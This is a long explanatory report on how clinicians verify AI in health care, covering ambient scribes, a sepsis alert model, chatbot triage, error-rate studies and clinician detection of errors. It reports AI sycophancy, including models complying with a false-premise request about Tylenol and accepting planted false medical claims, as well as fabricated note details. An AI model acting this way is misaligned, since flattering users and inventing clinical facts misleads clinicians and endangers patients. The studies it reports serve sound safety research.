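# Verification, safety protections and critical thinking in the use of AI in health care

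## What does it mean to check an AI output in health care?

Clinicians and patients now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write medical notes, watch for signs of serious illness and answer questions about health. Many of these tools rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers, summaries or recommendations in ordinary language. Others are statistical models that turn a patient's measurements into a risk score. All of them make mistakes, and a health system that uses them needs a way to catch mistakes before they reach a patient.

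A validation layer is any check, by software or a person, that takes place between an AI output and an action based on it. Examples include a doctor reading a draft note before signing it and a program comparing the drugs in the note with the pharmacy's list. An arrangement has a clinician in the loop if a clinician must review the output before it affects care, while the AI is autonomous if its output takes effect without a clinician approving it first.

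### Three settings

An ambient scribe is an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe the one they use in the cardiology department of the OLVG hospital in Amsterdam. It works inside the hospital's electronic health record software, Epic. The doctor opens the patient's chart, asks for consent and taps a phone, which serves as the microphone. Between 15 and 60 seconds after the visit, a complete progress note appears in the usual place in the record, sometimes with suggested orders. The doctor then reads, corrects and signs the note.

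In one draft, the stomach drug pantoprazole had become *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, which is an easy error to spot. Another draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had told the cardiologist about an earlier cancer. This second error is a hallucination, a statement produced by an AI system that its source or the medical evidence does not support. An omission is a clinically relevant fact that was in the source but is missing from the AI output, so there is no odd text for a reader to notice.

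The second setting is warnings inside the patient's record, which are a form of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician advice or warnings about a particular patient. Epic sells a model that predicts sepsis, the organ damage that an infection can set off and a leading cause of death in hospital. The model, which is not an LLM, combines vital signs, laboratory results and other entries into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 minutes and triggers an alert when the score passes a threshold. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the current version in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A nurse might see the alert for a 70-year-old who had bowel surgery two days ago and whose pulse and white blood cell count have risen since yesterday. These changes could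 be signs of sepsis or part of an ordinary recovery from the operation.

The third setting has no clinician. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot feature, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. One case described a 36-year-old man with asthma who was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. Three physicians had rated the case an emergency, but when given only the symptoms, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 15 of 16 runs.

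The test required a single letter from A to D as the answer, and this format can change the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, wrote their own asthma case and gave it to other chatbot models, without access to ChatGPT Health itself. One of them, GPT-5.2, recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. On the original emergency cases, however, free-text answers scored worse than letters. The asthma answer is therefore a fair example of what a chatbot can tell a sick person, but it is a poor guide to how often chatbots give such answers.

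### How many physicians use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. But the full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), labels the 81% "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% of respondents who picked at least one use from a list of 17 with the 9% who did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The 72% is more comparable to the 2023 figure, but only roughly, because the AMA has since lengthened the list.

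The most common use is summarising research and standards of care (39%), followed by discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), visit notes and billing codes (28%), chart summaries (28%), draft replies to patients' messages (19%), translation (18%) and help with diagnosis (17%). Most of this is text that somebody else will later read and rely on. The figures are self-reported, so they leave out any AI that physicians use without recognising it, and the 9% who are unsure suggest that this happens. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the makers of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, estimate that 40% of US doctors use it daily.

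### Validation and verification

The difference between validation and verification matters, though people use the words loosely. Validation means testing whether an AI system performs well enough for a stated use, before or during that use. Verification means checking whether a particular AI output is correct and fits the patient.

The sepsis model ranked patients well, but most of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues validated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Their main measure was the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored between 0.82 and 0.92, which is good and clearly better than the previous version. When they set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between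 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Both results are true at once because sepsis is uncommon. In 1,000 encounters at the University of Michigan, the site with the lowest figures, about 41 involve sepsis, and the model flags 25 of those. It also flags 17% of the other 959 encounters, or 163. So 25 of the 188 alerts are correct. A hospital could reasonably decide on this evidence that the model is worth having. But the nurse with the surgical patient knows only that the patient has about a one in eight chance of having sepsis, and still has to go and check.

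Validating a model at one hospital does not guarantee that it will work at another, or that it will keep working at the first. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a threshold set at one would catch a different share of cases at the other. Performance can also change over time, known as drift, as patients, practice or the software change. A hospital can test a system locally without risk by running it silently. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) did this at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The model scored patients for almost six months without clinicians seeing the scores. The researchers checked for drift week by week and found none.

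### One recommendation, three steps

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides verification into three acts. An invented case shows how they differ. An 82-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. His doctor describes the case to an LLM, which recommends a newer blood thinner and cites a large trial and a guideline.

To check whether the sources exist and contain what the LLM attributes to them, the doctor follows two links and finds two passages. This takes a few minutes and little expertise, and the doctor knows when it is done.

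The next step is to check the interpretation. Suppose the LLM wrote that the drug cuts strokes by a fifth. The figure is in the trial, but the researchers compared the drug with an older blood thinner, not with no treatment, and excluded people with badly failing kidneys. To discover this, the doctor must read the methods and know enough about trials to wonder what the comparison was. Nothing in the LLM's answer is false, but it will mislead a reader who doesn't know these details.

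Then the doctor has to decide whether the conclusion applies to this man. His kidney function has declined in each of his last three tests, and he bled from a stomach ulcer in the spring. He also takes ibuprofen for his back, which raises the risk of another bleed, but it isn't in his record because he buys it at the supermarket. The trial measured strokes in people who were mostly fitter than he is, and the guideline gives a general rule. To weigh the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed in him, which neither source does, the doctor has to examine him, ask what he takes and which outcome he fears more, and search for evidence that the LLM did not cite.

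Each step of checking takes more work because the doctor has more material to review, from two passages to two whole documents, and then to everything relevant about the disease and the patient. By the last step, the doctor has more or less rebuilt the argument from scratch, and Ashoo reasonably asks how much effort the AI has saved. Asking the LLM to explain its recommendation saves little work, because the explanation is also generated text and may not reflect how the model reached the recommendation. Ashoo concedes that there is little direct evidence on whether physicians notice a faulty synthesis when every citation is accurate, so it is uncertain how often they fail at the last step.

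The first step in checking a scribe's note is to compare it with the conversation, which may be possible only for a limited time. OLVG's system, for example, deletes the recording after a week, and after that the doctor has to check the note against memory.

### When "correct" is in dispute

Some AI outputs, such as whether a patient takes pantoprazole, have a clear right answer, but the right diagnosis is often less clear. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives an example from multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow. One criterion for the diagnosis is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow. If a specialist counts 200 cells and finds 18 that are clearly plasma cells and four that might be, the figure is 9% without the four and 11% with them. Experienced specialists disagree about such cells, and Gitau argues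 that neither side is simply wrong, because the profession has never fully written down the standard that both are applying.

An AI system that classifies these cells learns from labels that specialists supplied. If the developers settle disagreements by majority vote, they label a borderline cell as a definite one, and the data no longer show that the specialists disagreed. An accuracy of 94% then means that the system's output matches the panel's majority label 94% of the time.

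Official definitions of sepsis can differ just as much. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. Of these, 5,832 met the definition common in research, 3,881 met the one the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use for surveillance, and 2,366 met a version of the one used for hospital quality reporting. For thousands of patients, whether an alert is correct therefore depends on which definition the hospital chooses.

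The chatbot tests have the same difficulty. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let models answer the emergency cases in free text, every answer counted as a miss advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the four-point scale classed as urgent rather than as an emergency. They also asked a physician to judge 15 answers chosen because they were contested, and the physician's own choice of urgency fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six. That proportion can't be generalized to ordinary cases, but it shows that a benchmark's answer key is itself a clinical opinion.

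Checking can still catch mistakes that are wrong by any standard, such as a wrong drug name. On a borderline diagnosis, a reviewer cannot certify the output as correct but can usefully check whether the AI has presented a close call as settled. Gitau would have systems either show their uncertainty or pass borderline cells to an expert without classifying them.

### The argument from embedding

When physicians look something up, they have already admitted that they don't know it. The answer appears in another window under someone else's name, and doubt comes naturally as they decide whether to believe it. The central argument for deliberate checks is that AI built into ordinary software removes this natural occasion for doubt.

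AI output appears without anyone asking for it. An AI scribe's note is already in its field when the doctor turns back to the screen. Something similar is happening to the public, as OpenAI has moved its health feature from a separate workspace into the main chatbot, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*. The output also looks like the text around it. Meijer and de Jong noticed that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and found the same habit unsafe with AI drafts, where every line needs reading. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that doctors using the province's approved scribes did not have to attest in the software that they had checked a note, although all 20 products had produced inaccurate notes in testing.

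An AI output also feeds later decisions. Alberta Doctors' Digest's *Beware of silent mistakes of ambient scribes* (2025) gives the example of a patient with pain in the right knee whose note puts it in the left. The error passes to the X-ray requisition and then to the surgical referral. The three documents now agree, which would normally be a reason to trust them. AI that reads the record can make this worse. OLVG's scribe draws on the chart as it writes, so it can match a spoken "diuretic" to the furosemide 20 mg on the medication list. But it will also draw on old mistakes in the chart, and anyone who then compares the new note with the record will find that they match.

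A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI outputs, as "the final filter". Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough scrutiny. Ashoo reports that a randomised trial found this bias even in physicians trained in AI. Over the years, clinicians who rely on a tool to perform a task may also lose the ability to do it themselves, which is known as deskilling. If so, they would become both less likely to doubt an output and less able to act on their doubts.

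The argument applies best to the scribe and least to the sepsis alert. An alert interrupts staff, and when three in four or more are false, they have good reason to question it. The more likely failure is that they stop looking at the alerts.

The investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel, however, argue in the medical journal JAMA that AI already diagnoses, prescribes and manages chronic disease better than physicians do, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. They say keeping a clinician in the loop may make care worse, because AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians who use AI.

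## How often is medical AI wrong, and in what ways?

The argument for using AI without a clinician in the loop depends partly on how often AI is wrong. Published error rates for medical AI range from below 2% to nearly 100%, and much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things.

### Kinds of error

Hallucinations in a clinical note can look ordinary. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial ambient scribes. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. That could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin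 from someone having a heart attack. The scribes also omitted information. When one doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis.

An AI system can also draw a wrong inference from correct facts. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of a tool for African primary care, describes a five-year-old with a runny nose and snoring that had lasted a month. The tool's output focused on treating sinusitis and did not address enlarged adenoids. According to Heydari and Alavi's *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026), Kim and colleagues evaluated models including Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 and attributed more than 64% of the hallucinations they found to faulty reasoning and the rest to gaps in knowledge. Kim and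 colleagues evidently count wrong inferences as hallucinations too. Heydari and Alavi note that researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination, which makes it hard to estimate how common hallucinations are.

AI sometimes accepts a false premise in a question. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, told models that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note advising people to take acetaminophen instead, even though Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen.

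Advice can also be sound in general but wrong for the patient, as the blood thinner might be for the 82-year-old man. Heydari and Alavi cite a 2025 comparison of eight AI systems on four clinical pharmacy problems, in which 75% of the systems overlooked contraindications, reasons a particular patient should not take a drug.

Some errors fit none of these descriptions well. In one of Fox and colleagues' consultations, the doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace. Two scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied. They did not invent the splint, but they recorded a rejected option as the treatment.

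### From sentences to notes

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that a June 2023 version of GPT-4 had written from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. Two doctors read each note sentence by sentence and labelled a sentence a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They also read each sentence of the transcript and labelled it an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

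Of 12,999 note sentences, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinated, and 84 of these hallucinations (44%) were major. Of 49,590 transcript sentences, 1,712 (3.45%) were omitted from the notes, and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major.

These percentages sound small because they are rates per sentence. The average note had 29 sentences and the average transcript had 110, so the average note contained about 0.42 hallucinations (29 × 1.47%), or roughly two for every five notes, and 3.8 omissions (110 × 3.45%). The averages for major errors alone were 0.19 hallucinations and 0.64 omissions per note.

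Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because a larger share of them are major. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The count may exaggerate this gap somewhat, since a missing fact that took up three sentences of conversation could be counted three times.

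The rates also pool 18 experiments with different instructions and methods, some of which worked badly, so they do not describe a finished product. One experiment, in which the LLM broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best had two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting instructions, and they both chose the improvements and measured them.

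### Why omissions are harder to see

Omissions from a note take more work to find than false statements in it, because the reader has no sentence to check and must instead recall the consultation and ask whether each important part is in the note. Even with a transcript, the doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study had almost four times as many sentences to read when they looked for omissions as when they checked the note's statements.

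A summary is supposed to leave things out, so whoever finds a gap must decide whether it is an error. This is harder when notes repeat facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that 32% of the facts they examined appeared in more than one place in the notes. A drug allergy might be missing from the allergy list but appear in the history, where the next doctor may not look for it.

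Clinicians may not miss omissions more often than other errors. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as objective mistakes. The difficulty of detecting omissions is better established for software, since the LLMs that Fox and colleagues used as checkers did little better than chance on them.

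### Correct conclusions without support

An AI system can also reach the right conclusion but give reasons that are not in its source. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, tested this on assessments of published research. Before reviewers combine the results of clinical trials, they rate each trial's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. Liang and colleagues gave 97 trial reports to GPT-5 (August 2025), o3-mini (January 2025) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024). Each model answered a standard set of questions about each trial and explained its answers.

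For each answer, a keyword search picked out five passages from the trial report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported the answer. The passages supported between 60% and 65% of answers, depending on the model. Agreement with human reviewers was much higher. When the ratings were grouped into two categories, GPT-5's overall conclusion matched the reviewers' for every trial, but the passages supported only about 63% of those conclusions.

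The study shows that agreement with an expert is weak evidence that an answer's stated reasons are in the source. A doctor who checks only whether a recommendation seems right would not notice that the reasons are missing from the source. The missing support does not mean that more than a third of the answers were wrong. Some of it is probably due to the search, because support rose as the researchers increased the number of passages from one to three to five. The study is also limited because GPT-5 judged its own answers and all the trials came from a single review of mental health programmes.

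### False claims in the source

Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested what happens when the source itself is wrong. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, they put more than 3.4 million queries containing false medical claims to 20 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives smaller totals of nine models and more than a million prompts, but a journal commentary hosted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center confirms the larger ones.

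The false claims came in three kinds of text. Physicians inserted one false recommendation, such as drinking cold milk to soothe bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. They also chose 140 health myths from online forums and checked a set of invented clinical cases. The basic prompt asked the model to identify false medical information, and a model was counted as accepting any false claim it didn't flag.

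Under the basic prompt, models accepted nearly a third of the false claims across all three kinds of text, according to HealthManagement's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*. They accepted 46.1% of those in discharge notes and 8.9% of those in forum posts, as Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements*. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of false claims overall, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4b-it accepted more than 60%. Some models trained specifically for medicine did worse than GPT-4o.

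Dennstädt takes the gap between discharge notes and forum posts as evidence that models respond more to how a claim is written than to whether it is true. The gap alone doesn't show this, because the claims also differed. Advice to avoid citrus fruit before a blood test is more plausible than the forum posts' advice about rectal garlic. The second part of the study provides better evidence because it changed the framing and kept the claim the same. Models accepted more claims when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed them, and fewer when it added that many people believed them.

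This matters for any AI that summarises records, since the records contain errors. Ambient scribes have a similar weakness when the patient and doctor speak through an interpreter, because a note can match what the interpreter said and still misreport the patient. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, a July 2026 study of simulated visits, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of 20 interpreter errors into their notes.

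Models are also prone to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user asks or believes. Chen and colleagues first confirmed that five models could match brand names to generic drugs, then gave each one 50 requests like the one about Tylenol. The three GPT models complied every time, and the most resistant model, a version of Llama, complied 42% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the relevant facts, GPT models rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. A test of medical knowledge would not have revealed the problem, because the models already had the knowledge they needed.

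### Ambient scribes

The best evidence from live use is *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a University of California, Davis study of 31 physicians who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians assessed 356 of their own draft notes, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real but misplaced or misattributed information in 9.3%. They also used a six-grade scale to rate how much harm each error could do if uncorrected, and 5.3% of the notes had an error in the top two grades. One draft included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. Another left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue.

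These physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and they could report only the errors they noticed. Fox and colleagues didn't rely on physicians noticing errors, but compared notes with transcripts. They collected 565 notes from three scribes in June and August 2026. One LLM proposed possible errors, and a panel of LLMs then tried to reject each one. After this check, 31.3% of notes still had at least one proposed error. The largest group of errors involved allergies and medicines. One note halved a paracetamol dose, and another replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with the allergy pill cetirizine. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, could have prevented some errors, such as invented names. When invented identities and dates were excluded, 24.8% of notes had an error.

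Doctors' own notes also contain errors. An earlier study cited by Asgari and colleagues found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. When Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes against their transcripts, every note had at least one material discrepancy, and in the larger of the two collections, most discrepancies were missing facts. But direct comparisons do not show that AI scribes do better. In one cited by Fox and colleagues, an AI scribe company found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. In another, with 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, the AI notes scored lower on every quality measure.

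### Where errors have fallen

Newer models make fewer errors on some tests. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts hallucinations in answers about stroke care. In October 2025, o3 produced nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro three and GPT-5 two. In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced one, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 produced none and made no critical mistakes. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 produced two hallucinations each that month, as many as GPT-5 had in October.

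Notes seem to have improved as well. BART, an older language model, averaged 3.9 errors and 6.6 omissions per note in a 2022 study that used the same collection of mock consultations as Asgari and colleagues. GPT-4 averaged fewer, with 0.42 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, although the two studies counted differently. If the comparison is roughly right, hallucinations fell much more than omissions.

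It is harder to tell whether commercial scribes are improving. Fox and colleagues tested three products and got no version number for any of them, so nobody can repeat the test on a known older version. The sycophancy and false-claims results come mainly from models that developers have since replaced, so they show that these weaknesses existed but are poor estimates of how today's best models would do.

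### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The same performance can produce very different percentages, depending on whether one counts sentences or notes. If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinations and they fall at random, about 35% of 29-sentence notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^29). A company could truthfully advertise 1.47% while a critic cites 35%. In practice errors cluster in some notes, so the share of affected notes would be lower.

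Other studies measure errors in different units. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports errors in 2% of 2,160 data points, each a detail such as a drug's name or strength. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff had seen hallucinations, but that figure is little help in estimating how many notes contained one.

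| Source | System and date | Unit counted | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Sentences in the note | Doctors | 1.47% hallucinated |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, June 2023 version | Sentences in the transcript | Doctors | 3.45% omitted |
| Liang and colleagues | GPT-5, August 2025 | Answers about a trial | GPT-5 | 36% without support |
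| Dennstädt | 20 models, published 2026 | Discharge notes with a planted false claim | Comparison with the planted claim | 46.1% accepted |
| Taylor and colleagues | One scribe, July–August 2024 | Notes | The treating physician | 11.5% with a hallucination |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, June and August 2026 | Notes | Panel of LLMs | 31.3% with any confirmed error |

Even studies that use the same unit may report different error rates because some reviewers are stricter than others. Fox and colleagues measured this effect by reviewing the same 115 notes in several ways. When they told Claude Opus 5 to reject any suspected error that it could defensibly reject, it confirmed errors in 27.8% of the notes. GPT-5.5, with the same instruction, confirmed errors in 54.8%. When they told Claude Opus 5 to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, it confirmed errors in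 96.5%. Two clinicians later judged 13 suspected errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and found all 13 to be genuine. This small sample suggests that the strict count is too low, but it doesn't establish the true rate.

How strictly reviewers judge errors also affects which types appear most common. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in three earlier audits but only 23% in Fox and colleagues' results. Their panel confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, partly because it did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note. When they counted the share of notes with an omission, as Taylor and colleagues did, the two results were close, at 15.4% and 18%. A hospital comparing two AI scribes therefore needs to use the same consultations, reviewers and unit of measurement for both.

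### Low rates at scale

If the UC Davis sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts from the pilot, which covered 31 physicians over two months, contained a potentially serious error. Meijer and de Jong cite a programme in which scribes assisted with more than 300,000 visits in ten weeks. At the same rate, about 16,000 of the drafts from those visits would have contained such an error before anyone corrected them.

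If better models cut the rate of potentially serious errors to one note in 1,000, about a fiftieth of the UC Davis figure, the larger programme would still produce about 300 of them in ten weeks. But a doctor who reads and signs 20 notes a day would see one only about every ten weeks.

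## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

A serious error in one draft out of 1,000 does no harm if the clinician who reads that draft catches it. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how often clinicians catch LLM errors, and several of the experiments are small.

Clinicians who check AI advice can over-rely on it by accepting wrong advice, or under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. Checking is useful only if clinicians accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. A study that counts only one type of error can be misleading, because a clinician could avoid over-reliance by rejecting all advice, or under-reliance by accepting all of it.

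### A trial with planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested over-reliance on AI in the trial that Ashoo mentions, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-4o recommendation on each, alongside the usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. The other half received recommendations without errors.

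Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had received which recommendations. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and those given flawed ones 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given error-free recommendations put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. These figures come from the preprint. The journal NEJM AI published the trial in April 2026, and Ashoo quotes matching first-diagnosis figures from that version (90% and 76%).

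The averages understate the effect of each error because half of the flawed group's cases contained none. If those physicians did as well as the comparison group on the three cases without errors, they put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the three cases with planted errors, which would mean an error lowered their accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. They still got most of these cases right, but some may never have seen the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

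### Limits of the trial

Every group in the trial used AI, so the gap between the groups reflects both the harm done by wrong advice and the loss of the right advice that the comparison group received. If physicians working alone would have put the correct diagnosis first in 76% of these cases, an AI that was wrong half the time would have left them no worse off than without it. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* that misleading explanations still lowered accuracy in a trial with 111 medical students, which did include a control group that saw no AI explanations.

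A tool that was wrong in half of all cases would also be unusually bad. If each error causes a loss of 29 points and the AI errs in one case in 20, the average loss is about 1.5 points per case. The loss per error might be larger in practice, though, because a physician who has seen only good advice for a week has less reason to doubt the next piece.

The trial can't show whether the training affected automation bias, because every participant had taken the course. Ashoo writes that it made no difference, but physicians without the training might have done worse.

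The effect may also have little to do with AI. A doctor who receives a wrong laboratory result or a misleading referral letter will probably reason less well too. In the trial's registration, listed in Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a larger gap in scores counts as a sign of stronger automation bias, but false information from any source could produce such a gap. To test whether doctors place special trust in machines, the researchers would have needed another group that received the same errors from a human colleague.

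This is a good objection to the trial's explanation, but it matters less to patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is just as bad if the doctor would also have believed a colleague. The explanation does affect which remedy is likely to work. If physicians trust AI too much, a cue to doubt it might help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, is based on this idea. If physicians cannot tell that the content is false, such a cue would help them little.

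### Finding hallucinations

A study in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026 tested whether junior clinicians noticed hallucinations in medical information generated by GPT-4o, which they used in simulated encounters. As Ashoo reports, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, which is a problem for any plan that relies on clinicians to read most carefully when a mistake could hurt the patient.

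Even with much better models, the large scribe programme would produce 300 potentially serious errors. At a detection rate of 15.8%, clinicians would catch about 47 of them and sign notes containing the other 253. This is only an illustration, because experienced doctors may do better than junior ones, and doctors who read a scribe's note were present at the conversation it describes, which may help them spot errors.

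A low detection rate can mean that clinicians rarely suspect errors, or that they are suspicious but cannot tell which statements are false. *Integrating AI into clinical education* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the second explanation. General practice trainees were tested on ChatGPT-4o output that included 87 hallucinations, which they detected with a mean accuracy of 55%. Their mean sensitivity was 0.39. Sensitivity measures how well people separate true items from false ones, regardless of how readily they call something false. A score of 0 means they cannot tell them apart, and a score of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct on a balanced test. More suspicion would have helped the trainees find more hallucinations, but they would also have rejected more correct answers.

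Doctors seem to notice AI errors more often in some settings. *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?* (2023) describes an experiment in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit and concludes that doctors would stop most unsafe AI recommendations. This may be because unsafe treatments are easier to recognise than invented facts. Intensive care doctors know which treatments are dangerous, but an invented detail about a patient's history can look real.

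*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Withholding the recommendation until the clinician has decided might reduce over-reliance, but clinicians might then be slow to change their minds when the tool is right.

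### Rejecting good advice

AI Consult, a tool used in Kenya, gives feedback after a clinician records a decision. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic health record. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who are not physicians and hold a three-year diploma. When an officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines and moves on, GPT-4o reads the record and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, and yellow means a moderate concern that the officer can choose to open. Red brings up a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer can keep the original decision.

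In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. They analysed 9,347 patients who visited between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unplanned emergency care, return visits for unresolved symptoms, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis.

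Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a difference. The adjusted odds were lower with AI even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher, probably because the groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the other group's. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

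Six family physicians on an expert panel reviewed 2,000 of the records. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis, a suitable treatment plan and a comprehensive note were each about 1.7 times as high with AI.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, judging both the advice and what the officer did with it. They rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

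| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

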